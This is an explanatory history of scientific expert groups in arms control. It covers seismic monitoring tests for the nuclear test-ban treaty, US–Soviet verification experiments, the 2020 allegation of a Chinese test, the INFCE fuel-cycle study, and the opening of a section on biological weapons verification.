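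Only 74 per cent of the stations' messages reached the centres at the first attempt, and 83 per cent after the centres asked for repeats. The rate was 96 per cent for Europe and 40 per cent for Peru. According to the Conference on Disarmament, poor organisation was probably the largest cause of the losses. Some countries gave late notice that they would take part, some messages carried the wrong headers, and the two weeks allowed for establishing communications were much too short. In some countries operators typed messages in by hand or fed them in on punched tape. The centres also requested repeats independently of each other, so stations often sent the same message several times.

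Small local events overwhelmed some analysts. Scott Base in Antarctica monitored 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus during the test, and other stations reported hundreds of quarry blasts. The Group asked for digital seismographs, better links to the weather services, at least six weeks of preparation and a coordinated procedure for repeats.

A data centre that receives only measurements must rely on the judgement of whoever read the seismogram. If it has the recorded waveform, known as Level II data, it can check the reading, but waveforms contain far more data. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging waveforms, and in 1987 the Group agreed to do so in a second test.

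The 1991 test covered 42 consecutive days of data and transmitted about 500 megabytes, partly over satellite links. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) reported that the communications worked very well, so weaknesses in the seismology became easier to see. Reports of about a fifth of the 65,000 wave arrivals came in after the deadline. The centres found no matching event for more than half of the 65,000 arrivals, partly because stations had reported so many small local signals. Half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up quarry blasts and collapsing mines, while Africa and South America had very few. The centres placed even some large earthquakes away from the plate boundaries where they should have been.

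The four centres also disagreed. They received essentially the same data and compared their results every day, yet only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four. Having several centres was politically attractive because no government had to trust one on a rival's territory. But four different lists of events would have given treaty members something new to quarrel about, which was probably one reason the Group chose a single centre for its third test.

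In its 1991 results, the Group acknowledged that it had not yet addressed how to tell explosions from earthquakes, which was "of crucial importance" to governments. In fifteen years the experts had worked on collecting, exchanging and locating signals, but not on the question that had divided their predecessors. Their consensus lasted partly because they left that question out, and partly because failures in the tests, such as a lost telex from Peru, did not weaken any government's negotiating position.

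### From the third test to the treaty

Negotiations on a complete test ban opened at the Conference on Disarmament in January 1994. In March the Group gave the negotiators its latest design: one international data centre, about 50 primary stations sending data continuously, 100 to 150 auxiliary stations sending data on request, and a national centre in each participating country. By August it was planning to test the design with 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations.

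The test and the treaty then influenced each other. Test results went to the negotiators, whose own experts were choosing stations for the treaty's International Monitoring System (IMS). *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network* (Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer, 1995) was draft advice for a late-November session of the Group held mainly to recommend the auxiliary network. The negotiators settled on 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. The Group dropped test stations that would not be in the treaty's network and pressed countries with stations on the treaty's list to join the test.

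The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) shows that by August 1996, 32 of the 50 primary stations were already running in the test, but only 38 of the 120 auxiliary ones. The Group had expected most of its 90 auxiliary stations to carry over, but too many were in North America, Europe and Australia, where stations were easy to find, so the treaty's experts cut those in favour of regions with poor coverage. The Group also listed what still needed work, including protecting the data against tampering, estimating depth and magnitude, and reducing excessive communications costs.

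The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996, a month after the Group's last meeting. The centre in Arlington kept running until February 2000 and catalogued 99,212 events. Engineers moved its software in stages to a permanent centre in Vienna, finishing early in 2002, and many members of the Group went to work for the new organisation or represented their governments there. Ringdal led an international effort to calibrate the network's location estimates. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, reports that specialists from about twenty countries attend its annual seminars. The full system also includes 11 stations that record sound under water, 60 that record very low-frequency sound in the air and 80 that sample the air for radioactive material.

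On the scale of policy effects, the Group's work is about as clear a case of creating an institution as the record offers. The treaty system uses the Group's division of stations into primary and auxiliary, its single centre, its software and many of its test stations, and no other body could have supplied all of these in 1996. Ringdal (1996) says the Group was a large part of the reason seismic monitoring was the most developed of the treaty's four technologies. The station lists support this view, although Ringdal was hardly a neutral judge.

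The Group did not bring about the test-ban negotiations. They began more than seventeen years after it started work, when the Cold War had ended and the main nuclear powers had mostly stopped testing. Without the Group, governments would probably still have negotiated a ban, but with a less convincing plan for monitoring it.

### Two measurements between rivals

While the Group was still sending telexes, American and Soviet scientists carried out two projects to take more direct measurements at each other's test sites. Private American scientists organised the first project against their government's wishes, and the two governments organised the second.

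On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near both countries' main test sites. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Council, and Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, led the project. The American seismologists included James Brune, who had helped develop the surface-wave method in the 1960s. In July they began recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, the first of three stations around the Soviet test site.

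The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests the year before, so the visitors had no Soviet nuclear explosions to measure and produced no yield estimates. They measured background noise, which was low, and how well the local rock carried seismic waves. High-frequency waves, which help to reveal small explosions, travelled well. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during its tests. In September 1987 the stations recorded chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes. The project therefore gave good evidence about the geology but only partial evidence about Soviet openness.

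The Soviet government changed its policy on access, letting foreign scientists run instruments beside its test site for the first time. American policy hardly changed. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop most American tests for a year. Supporters could cite the new stations, but Congress dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit that October, and the Reagan administration continued testing.

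The official measurement concerned a 1974 treaty in which the two governments had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified the treaty and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Geology explained much of the suspicion. If the gap of about half a magnitude unit between Kazakhstan and Nevada held at all yields, using the Nevada formula without correction would overestimate the yield of a Soviet explosion by a factor of about 4.5. American officials applied a correction, but they argued for years about its size.

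In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured one nuclear explosion at the other's site, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans favoured measuring yield with an electrical cable lowered into a hole close to the bomb, rather than from distant seismic readings. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast it shortens, which gives the speed of the shock and from that the yield. The American government put this method's uncertainty at about 30 per cent and that of its seismic estimates at a factor of two. Many seismologists thought the government was exaggerating the seismic error to justify the more intrusive method. The two sides also exchanged yields for some past tests, which helped seismologists calibrate their own estimates.

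In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol that allowed both methods. The US Senate approved the treaty that September by 98 votes to none, and it entered into force in December, sixteen years after it was signed. The two explosions gave both governments a procedure that each had tried on the other's territory, though they could not have shown that the Soviet Union had always kept to the limit. Both governments had also decided before the experiment that they wanted the treaty ratified, whereas in 1986 the American government did not want a complete ban.

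### What the network could not settle in Washington

The United States signed the 1996 treaty on the day it opened for signature. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, short of the two-thirds majority required. Opponents argued that small or muffled explosions could escape detection, and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing weapons. The first objection was partly about seismology, but seismic monitoring could not address the second.

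The US National Academies studied both questions. Their committee reported in 2002 that a fully working network could detect and identify explosions as small as about 100 tonnes in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa. It also found that a country testing in secret could not be confident of hiding an explosion above one or two kilotons, even by setting it off in an underground cavity. A second committee reported in 2012 that detection had improved further and that the United States could maintain its weapons without nuclear tests as long as it paid for the necessary laboratories and staff. The Senate did not vote on the treaty again.

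The Academies gave their answers in tonnes of explosive yield, while the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. The reports could reassure senators who thought a rival would gain little from a hidden 500-tonne test, but those who wanted proof of complete compliance could accept every figure and still vote no. The committees addressed what a rival could gain from small tests, though that was partly a military judgement. Party politics also mattered, as in 1999, when only four Republicans voted for the treaty.

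The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In the meantime, a preparatory organisation in Vienna, usually known as the CTBTO, runs the monitoring system, which detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

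### Two very small events in 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. Just before making the allegation, he mentioned President Trump's October 2025 announcement that the United States would resume testing, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. American officials had raised suspicions about the Lop Nur test site before. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' analysis *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* cites a public warning by an intelligence chief in 2019 and a State Department report of 2020.

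The treaty organisation's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, responded the same day that the system could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb (CTBTO, 2026). He said it had found no event on that date consistent with a nuclear test, and that later analysis had not changed the result. On 11 February the Chinese ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this finding to refute the accusation (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026).

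Six days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, added that the explosion had occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, with a magnitude of about 2.75. Floyd then issued a fuller statement, saying that the system had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO (2026) could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. ThePrint reported that the recordings came from a station in Kazakhstan.

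Floyd's two statements are consistent, but it was easy to read too much into the first. Finding nothing that looks like a nuclear test is strong evidence against a large explosion but weak evidence against one of 20 tonnes. The Nevada formula of 1981 equates magnitude 2.75 with about 36 tonnes. Adjusting it for the stronger signals that explosions produce in Kazakhstan, while keeping the same slope, gives about 8 tonnes. Both estimates extrapolate to yields well below those of the explosions used to derive the formulas, and a muffled explosion could have been much larger.

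The locations do little to support the American case. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Japan Institute of International Affairs, 2026) places the coordinates of the two events well over 100 kilometres from the test site. They are also about 60 kilometres apart, so a single explosion cannot easily account for both events, though location estimates for such faint signals can be badly wrong. The American government may have other intelligence, but neither government has shown from the seismic evidence whether China conducted a test.

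More sensitive stations nearby might reduce the doubt, but they depend on the host country's cooperation. PISM notes that the 2020 State Department report accused China of blocking the organisation's access to data from sensors on its territory. In 1958, Western experts had already refused to rely on stations staffed by a suspected country because, as Richards and Zavales recount, someone there could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires.

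Even with perfect access, seismic monitoring would miss some experiments. VCDNP (2026), a briefing from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, explains that the treaty's zero-yield standard also bans "hydronuclear" tests, which release very little nuclear energy. The treaty provides for on-site inspections in such disputes, and inspectors could look for radioactive gases if they arrived soon enough. But no state can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

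## A study by 66 countries: the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation

In October 1977 delegates from 40 countries met in Washington to begin a study of the *nuclear fuel cycle*, which covers everything that happens to reactor fuel from the uranium mine to the waste store. President Jimmy Carter had proposed the study, hoping to turn America's allies away from reprocessing. By the time the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) ended in February 1980, 66 countries had joined. Their experts accepted several of Carter's economic arguments but would not rank one fuel cycle as more dangerous than another. Carter's officials soon cited the findings as a reason to relax his policy.

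### Carter's quarrel with his allies

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. American officials, who had earlier encouraged reprocessing abroad, grew wary of it. Carter came out against reprocessing early in his election campaign, partly to win over environmentalists, according to *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* (2002).

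On 24 March 1977 Carter signed a directive that deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and sought a worldwide pause in sensitive nuclear developments. During the pause, an international study would work on "the development and promotion of alternative, non-sensitive nuclear fuel cycles". Carter had therefore decided what the study should recommend before anyone had agreed to take part. Oplinger (1980), a National Security Council official, attached a copy of the directive to the memorandum *PRC Option's Paper re Non-Proliferation* because colleagues tended to forget it.

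Carter preferred a *once-through* cycle, in which a country stores its spent fuel and eventually buries it with the plutonium still inside. A country that reprocesses the fuel can put the plutonium back into ordinary reactors (*thermal recycling*) or use it in breeder reactors. Either way, it ends up with separated plutonium, which is far easier to turn into a bomb than spent fuel.

West Germany, France and Japan had little uranium and saw reprocessing as the way to breeder reactors and energy independence, according to an American briefing paper summarised in *Carter. NLC-4-1-1-2-3* (2021). France and Britain also planned to sell reprocessing to other countries. In 1977 Ryukichi Imai, an adviser to the Japanese Foreign Ministry, conceded that plutonium was not yet an economic fuel, but he wanted Japan to keep developing the technology. He suggested restricting it to the United States, the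 Soviet Union, the European Community and Japan. His remarks appear in declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018).

The United States had some power over Japan because it supplied most of Japan's reactor fuel and had the right to veto its reprocessing. Japan had nearly finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai Mura, and Prime Minister Fukuda called his country's nuclear goals a matter of life and death. Under a compromise reached in September 1977, Japan could reprocess a limited amount of fuel for two years. In return, it would experiment with leaving the plutonium mixed with uranium, delay a plant for making pure plutonium oxide, and take no major steps towards a much larger reprocessing plant during the international study.

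The United States had no such veto within EURATOM, the European Community's nuclear organisation. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required the President to obtain one or end nuclear cooperation with the Community, and which applied new conditions to existing contracts. Developing countries complained that suppliers who withheld parts of the fuel cycle were breaking Article IV of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises members the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. They would have seen Imai's proposal as confirmation of this.

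### Eight groups and no obligations

The Washington conference agreed that INFCE would be "a technical and analytical study and not a negotiation". Governments would receive the results but would not be bound by them. The founding communiqué, quoted in the European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980), also promised to respect each country's choices and not to jeopardise its fuel cycle policy. These terms brought in governments that would have refused to let their programmes be judged. They also made it very unlikely that INFCE would recommend what Carter's directive had asked for.

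Countries volunteered to chair the eight working groups.

| Working group | Co-chairs |
|---|---|
| Fuel and heavy water availability | Canada, Egypt, India |
| Enrichment availability | France, West Germany, Iran |
| Assurances of long-term supply | Australia, Philippines, Switzerland |
| Reprocessing, plutonium handling, recycling | Japan, United Kingdom |
| Fast breeders | Belgium, Italy, Soviet Union |
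| Spent fuel management | Argentina, Spain |
| Waste management and disposal | Finland, Netherlands, Sweden |
| Advanced fuel cycles and reactors | South Korea, Romania, United States |

Countries tended to volunteer to lead work on subjects in which they had a stake. Japan and Britain, which led the work on reprocessing, were both planning large new reprocessing plants. The three countries in charge of breeders all took part in breeder projects. They had the expertise, but were unlikely to conclude that their own programmes were a mistake. The United States co-chaired the group on alternatives that were still largely theoretical.

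The 22 co-chairs formed a Technical Co-ordinating Committee, which wrote the overall summary. It elected Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor on the American delegation, as its "temporary" chairman and reconfirmed him at each meeting until the end. The International Atomic Energy Agency organised meetings, acted as secretariat to the committee and the plenary conferences, and provided scientific secretaries or rapporteurs for six of the eight groups. It also contributed technical work. Skjoldebrand, the Agency official who coordinated that work, reports in *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* that the Agency reproduced some 25,000 pages of material.

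INFCE's working groups operated by consensus and produced no dissenting reports. The final conference noted this with satisfaction but acknowledged that not every member agreed with every word. The working groups had no national appendices, unlike the seismologists of the Group of Scientific Experts, so they had to address disagreements in the main text, usually by describing a range of views.

Accounts differ on the study's size. Skjoldebrand counts 134 working group meetings and 66 countries. *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (1980), an article in the journal Energy Policy, counts 61 meetings and 519 experts from 46 countries. Both meeting counts supposedly cover the eight working groups, so the higher one may include subgroups. The 46 countries were probably the ones that sent experts to the groups, while others attended only the plenary conferences. The European Commission's list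 also names 66 countries, including Israel, Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa, but not China.

### What the experts agreed on

INFCE's economic findings partly supported Carter's case against reprocessing. Reprocessing is expensive, and the plutonium it recovers is worth only as much as the uranium it replaces. The experts concluded that thermal recycling was unlikely to bring a large economic advantage. Some governments still wanted it as insurance against losing access to uranium.

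The experts thought breeders were more promising. If builders could reduce capital and fuel costs, the savings could be considerable, and industry could deploy a significant number by 2000. But a country that developed its own breeders would have to accept heavy early losses and build a new industrial base, so the experts thought breeders made sense mainly for countries with large electricity grids and advanced nuclear programmes. This conclusion was based partly on engineering, since a small grid cannot easily cope when one very large power station shuts down. It also separated America's allies from most developing countries, although the experts did not mention politics.

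INFCE undermined another common argument for reprocessing, that a country must do it to dispose of its waste. The experts found that countries could store spent fuel safely for long periods, and that burying it without reprocessing appeared realistic. They also found that the environmental effects of waste differed too little between fuel cycles to decide the choice. This finding was narrower than it sounds, because INFCE's terms of reference did not include a full study of safety.

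The experts also generally agreed that research reactors, many of which ran on bomb-grade uranium, should use less enriched uranium. They thought that most could switch, provided that the change did not raise costs or reduce what scientists could do with the reactors.

Carter had hoped above all for a technical solution that would let countries use nuclear power without handling material fit for weapons. The experts reviewed ten technical measures, including co-processing, in which a plant never completely separates plutonium from uranium, and spiking, in which it adds radioactive material to make the plutonium dangerous to handle. They concluded that such measures would do a lot to prevent theft but little to stop a government from making weapons. A thief may have no way to purify or shield the material, while a government that owns a reprocessing plant has the equipment and staff to do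 so. The experts had more confidence in safeguards and, potentially, in institutional arrangements such as multinational ownership of plants and international storage of plutonium.

### A refusal to rank

The sharpest dispute was over whether some fuel cycles carry more risk of proliferation than others. INFCE concluded that no single judgement could hold for all countries and all times, because the risk depended on which facilities a country already had, how the technology developed and what safeguards applied. The breeder group went further and estimated that, in the long term, diversion from a breeder cycle posed no greater difficulties than diversion from a once-through cycle. "In the long term" matters because the radiation that protects spent fuel fades over decades, leaving the plutonium easier to extract.

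In a memorandum summarised by the National Security Archive, one American official thought it "intellectually dishonest" of the Europeans to insist that separated plutonium was not significantly riskier than spent fuel. For planning purposes, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that turning plutonium oxide into weapon components would take one to three weeks, and that starting from spent fuel would take one to three months, assuming that the necessary plants exist. A country without a reprocessing plant would also have to build one before it could extract plutonium from spent fuel. INFCE's experts were right that risks vary between countries, but two fuel cycles can still be compared in the same country under the same safeguards.

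The US Department of Energy made such a comparison in a national study that ran alongside INFCE. The study found that a once-through cycle in ordinary reactors resisted proliferation better than any cycle using pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980), a memorandum to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, quoted this finding. The American study was no more neutral than INFCE, since it needed approval only from a government that had already given up commercial reprocessing. But it shows that experts could rank the cycles if their terms of reference and sponsors allowed it.

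### Forecasts that were far too high

INFCE's economic findings depended heavily on how much nuclear power the world would build. Rapid growth would use up cheap uranium, raise uranium prices and make plutonium more valuable. INFCE forecast nuclear capacity only for countries outside the communist bloc, using estimates from national governments and studies by international energy agencies. The table compares its forecasts with lower ones that the US Department of Energy made for the same countries in July 1979, and with the approximate capacity that the whole world actually had at the end of each year, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor records. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor.

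| Year | INFCE forecast (gigawatts) | US Department of Energy forecast | Actual capacity, whole world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 245–274 | 216–247 | 245 |
| 1990 | 373–462 | 305–376 | 320 |
| 1995 | 550–770 | 418–552 | 340 |
| 2000 | 850–1,200 | 550–750 | 350 |

Total nuclear capacity in 2000 was well under half of INFCE's lowest forecast even with the communist and formerly communist countries included, and about 300 gigawatts without them. The American forecast was closer, but even its low end was nearly twice the actual figure. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected, construction costs rose, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 turned many voters against nuclear power.

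INFCE's uranium forecasts were also too high. It expected annual demand in 2000 of between 117,000 and 208,000 short tons of uranium oxide, depending on the mix of reactors, but reactors worldwide needed about 83,000. The experts thought mines could produce 143,000 to 156,000 short tons a year at their peak in the 1990s. In 2000, mines produced only about 47,000, and stockpiles and dismantled Soviet warheads met much of the remaining demand. The price of uranium fell from more than $40 a pound in the late 1970s to less than $10 by 2000, without adjusting for inflation.

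Cheap uranium removed most of the economic case for breeders. France closed Superphénix, the largest breeder ever built, in the late 1990s. Japan's Monju reactor operated for 250 days in more than 20 years before the government decided in 2016 to scrap it. Technical problems contributed to both failures, but higher uranium prices would have given the owners a stronger reason to persist.

American officials already knew that the forecasts were too high. *Nonproliferation Strategy for 1980 and Beyond* (Vance and Smith, 1980), a strategy paper that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance forwarded to Carter in February 1980, called them "outdated and much too high" and proposed saying so at the final conference. The high forecasts stayed in the reports. Governments had supplied many of the figures from their own plans, and because the reports were adopted by consensus, a delegation that wanted lower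 figures had to persuade other governments to admit that they would miss their targets.

### Keeping score in Washington

The *INFCE Status Report*, which American officials wrote in November 1979, listed four gains and five losses. The gains were that INFCE would call the economic advantages of thermal recycling marginal, play down developing countries' need for reprocessing and breeders, accept that countries could dispose of spent fuel without reprocessing it, and support lower enrichment for research reactors. The losses were exaggerated forecasts of nuclear growth, underestimates of future uranium supplies, a strong economic case for breeders, an assessment that came close to calling all fuel cycles equally risky, and too much confidence in safeguards and "vague" institutional measures. The case for breeders rested on the forecasts of nuclear growth and uranium supply.

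Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, wrote the strategy paper that Vance forwarded. He judged that INFCE had been useful and had eased tensions with the allies, at least while it lasted. But he reported that when delegations disagreed, usually only a small minority shared the American view.

INFCE's end also removed a reason for putting off decisions. The United States had postponed a permanent policy on requests to reprocess American-supplied fuel in France, Britain and Japan, and on what the owners could do with the plutonium. Under an interim policy, officials considered each transfer request separately and approved it if the owner had run out of storage space, or if the reprocessing contract predated Carter's policy and approval served other non-proliferation aims. They had not refused any. At home, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had suspended its hearings on plutonium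 fuel for the duration of the study.

Smith wanted to give advanced countries approval for several years at a time, and INFCE gave him arguments for this. It had recognised breeders as a reasonable option for countries like Japan. It had also concluded that suppliers should use their veto rights predictably and in line with what both sides had understood when they made their agreement. The Japanese delegation had drafted this conclusion. INFCE's findings were not binding, but they could still constrain the United States, the study's sponsor, because the 1978 Act gave them some legal weight. It said that the restrictions on reprocessing should not prejudice "open and objective consideration" of the findings.

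Some of Carter's staff thought that Smith had conceded too much. One objected in a White House memorandum, summarised in *Carter. NLC-7-31-7-19-3* (2021), that Smith's speech on INFCE had departed from the text officials had cleared. Smith had accepted INFCE's decision not to generalise about the risks of different fuel cycles. He had also offered to work towards international storage of plutonium, which the staff member feared could make the spread of plutonium seem legitimate.

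By March, people in the United States were claiming that their government agreed with all the reports' findings in favour of reprocessing. Hanrahan drafted a reply for the nuclear commissioners to use that stressed the findings on spent fuel storage and the small benefit of thermal recycling. A group of American scientists and engineers, including seven Nobel laureates, cited INFCE in a letter urging Carter to have the plutonium hearings resumed. A bill to force the Commission to reopen the hearings failed in committee by one vote.

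In May an interagency group prepared a decision paper for Carter and the Policy Review Committee (PRC), a cabinet-level body. The PRC's *Nonproliferation Planning Assumptions* (1980) described INFCE's analysis and recent trends as "both encouraging and disappointing". It offered a choice between continuing to decide case by case and approving whole programmes in advance. The more generous version of advance approval would cover breeder research in countries with large grids, advanced nuclear programmes and good non-proliferation records. Two of these criteria closely matched INFCE's description of where breeders made sense. Only Japan and western Europe met all three at the time.

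This choice reflected a disagreement about power. Smith argued that the allies would go ahead whatever Washington did, so it should trade its consent for their help in restricting exports and deferring thermal recycling. In *Non-proliferation Planning Assumptions*, Smith (1980) admitted to Edmund Muskie, who had just replaced Vance, that the 1977 policy had overestimated American influence as a fuel supplier. Oplinger called the plan a surrender. He calculated that any one of the three big reprocessing plants planned in France, Britain and Japan would produce more plutonium than all the world's breeder research could use. He thought the surplus would push countries into thermal recycling even if breeders failed.

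Oplinger also thought that the United States could still make the plants uneconomic by refusing consent. He wrote that more than half of the spent fuel that the new French and British plants might reprocess was under American control. According to the decision paper, Japan's share was 24 per cent and most of the remainder was outside American control. Oplinger may have been counting only the fuel of foreign customers, but neither document explains the difference. INFCE could not help answer whether refusing consent would make the plants uneconomic, because that depended on contracts and on how much damage to relations with Japan Carter was prepared to accept.

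The White House Council on Environmental Quality opposed Smith on different grounds. It argued that European and Japanese programmes were already in trouble, that events were proving the United States right about breeders, and that continued pressure might help end the programmes. Smith replied that the allies had a right to judge their own energy needs. The Council was broadly right about the economics but probably wrong to expect governments to abandon their plans soon, since France and Britain both opened their large new plants in the 1990s.

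The European Commission's report to the Community's member governments was more reassuring. It said INFCE had "by and large" confirmed the Community's policy of keeping open the option to recycle plutonium in ordinary reactors as well as breeders. The Commission also thought INFCE had shown that Carter's search for radically different fuel cycles was most unlikely to succeed. The working group reports give some support to both points, and also to the quite different points that Hanrahan selected for the American commissioners. The Commission gave little weight in its main text to the finding that recycling in ordinary reactors would save little money, and left it to an annex.

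Still, the Commission did not think the argument was over. It said the idea that countries could easily reach a political consensus was an illusion, and it complained that INFCE had not ended the fear of unilateral changes in supply. It concluded that the Community should insist on a free choice of technologies in the coming negotiations.

### Supply, storage and research reactors

Those negotiations achieved little. In 1980 the International Atomic Energy Agency created a Committee on Assurances of Supply, open to all its members, to work out principles acceptable to both suppliers and customers. INFCE had described the problem well. Suppliers wanted to be able to stop exports if a customer became dangerous, while customers wanted a guarantee that the rules would not change after they had built their reactors. The committee met until 1987 without agreeing on principles, and a United Nations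 conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation failed to resolve the same question that year.

INFCE's experts also discussed an international fuel bank, from which a country could draw if a supplier cut it off for reasons unrelated to proliferation. The Agency opened such a bank in Kazakhstan in 2017. Its founders had revived the proposal in the 2000s with new money and because of new worries, particularly about enrichment in Iran, so INFCE deserves credit for little more than an early description of the idea.

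The plan for international plutonium storage looked more likely to succeed. The Agency's statute already allowed countries to deposit surplus plutonium with the Agency, and experts from 24 countries were drafting a scheme when INFCE ended. Plutonium would go into an international store as soon as a plant had separated it, and the owner could withdraw it only for a stated peaceful use. Smith told Carter there would be a storage system "with or without us", and that the United States should join the talks to make it strong.

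The experts finished in 1982 without agreeing on a scheme for international plutonium storage, and governments never created one. They disagreed about when an owner could have its plutonium back. West Germany wanted a guarantee of return, Argentina feared that the rules would be too strict, and the United States did not want an international body to release plutonium that Washington would have withheld. In 1997 nine countries with civil plutonium programmes agreed on guidelines for managing it and began to publish their holdings each year. This made the surpluses visible but left them under national control.

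Research reactors have a much better record. In 1978, while INFCE was still under way, the United States began a programme to convert them to uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, which is impractical for a bomb. At that level, a fuel element needs nearly five times as much uranium to contain the same amount of uranium-235 as one enriched to 93 per cent, and slightly more to make up for the neutrons absorbed by the extra uranium-238. Because the element has to fit into the same space, engineers had to develop much denser fuels. American regulators approved an important one, based on uranium silicide, in 1988. By the early 2020s, more than 100 research reactors and medical isotope plants had converted to low-enriched uranium or shut down.

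INFCE did not start the effort to convert research reactors from highly enriched uranium. Carter's directive had already named the fuel as a danger, and the United States supplied much of it, so it could have pressed its customers without an international study. Through INFCE, the reactor owners' governments agreed that conversion was desirable and usually feasible, which probably made the programme look less like another American demand. Conversion also required governments to give up far less than ending reprocessing would have. An operator could keep the reactor and most of its scientific uses, and no country had planned its energy supply around highly enriched fuel.

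### Reagan's reversal

Carter allowed Smith to hold exploratory talks with European and Japanese officials in the summer of 1980, but lost the election that November. In July 1981 President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would not hinder reprocessing or breeder development in countries with advanced nuclear programmes where it saw no proliferation risk. In October he lifted the deferral of commercial reprocessing at home.

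The American nuclear industry did not take up the offer. No company opened a commercial reprocessing plant, and in 1983 Congress stopped paying for the country's main breeder project, at Clinch River in Tennessee. Allies benefited more. In 1987 the Reagan administration agreed to give Japan long-term advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, and the agreement took effect the next year. South Korea asked why it could not have the same right, and this grievance later led to a joint study with the United States of pyroprocessing, a different method.

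Reagan's policy resembled Smith's proposal, and both fitted INFCE's view that breeders suited countries with advanced programmes, but this is weak evidence that INFCE influenced Reagan. Carter had acknowledged in April 1977, before INFCE began, that Japan, France, Britain and West Germany had special energy needs, and said he was not trying to impose his will on them. Reagan also favoured nuclear power and wanted better relations with the allies, so he would probably have changed the policy anyway. INFCE's effect on the Carter administration is clearer, because Smith and his colleagues used its findings to argue for a change of policy. But one of Muskie's advisers suspected that Smith, whom he called a "life-long nuclear power advocate", had needed little persuading.

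### Failure, delay or slow persuasion

INFCE failed to achieve what Carter's directive set out. It found no fuel cycle that would let countries produce nuclear power without proliferation risk, and it did not persuade the allies to give up reprocessing. The National Security Archive's account stresses both failures. But no study could have fulfilled some of Carter's hopes, because no chemical process can prevent a determined government from extracting the plutonium in its spent fuel. The interagency paper listed the lack of a technical fix among its disappointments, but this finding was a useful answer to a question Carter had asked. The refusal to compare risks is harder to defend, because the evidence for at least a limited comparison was available.

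The case that INFCE gained time is stronger, at least for Japan, where two decisions have a documented link to it. Japan promised to make no major moves towards a large reprocessing plant during the study, and it delayed the plutonium oxide plant partly to wait for the results. The delay did not spread to Europe, where France was already building and Britain was preparing to build. Waiting also weakened the position of American officials, who had to take up contentious decisions in an election year, after INFCE's findings had strengthened the other side.

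It is unclear whether INFCE also changed minds slowly. By 1980 most participants accepted that thermal recycling had little economic advantage, and several governments later lost interest in it. But France began to recycle plutonium in its ordinary reactors in 1987, and other European countries did so too, because slow breeder development had left them with plutonium to use up, much as Oplinger had predicted. Where governments retreated from reprocessing, low uranium prices, high costs and public opposition explain most of the change. In 1980 a report by Japan's own Atomic Energy Research Institute concluded that the country did not need the second reprocessing plant. The report may have been more telling than anything in INFCE's nine volumes, and a White House official called it "something of a bombshell".

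The Japanese government continued with the plant regardless. By 2017 Japan owned 48 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Europe, with no clear plan for using it. One scenario in the American decision paper of 1980 had projected a Japanese surplus of about 60 tonnes by 2000. In July 2018, after pressure from the United States and China, the Japanese Atomic Energy Commission announced that Japan would reduce its stockpile.

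## A review of verification methods for the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but gives nobody the job of checking that its members comply. In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to review possible verification methods. The group examined 21 methods and found that none was reliable alone, though some might help, particularly in combination. Governments then spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have combined several of them, until the United States rejected it in July 2001. A new working group holds its last session in December 2026. On verification, it is likely to agree at most to set up another group to discuss the subject.

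### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969. Many military planners doubted that the weapons were useful, since germs act slowly and can spread back to the army that releases them. Governments therefore saw little danger in a ban they could not enforce. The Soviet Union was also reluctant to admit inspectors, as it had been in the test-ban talks. A party to the convention that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

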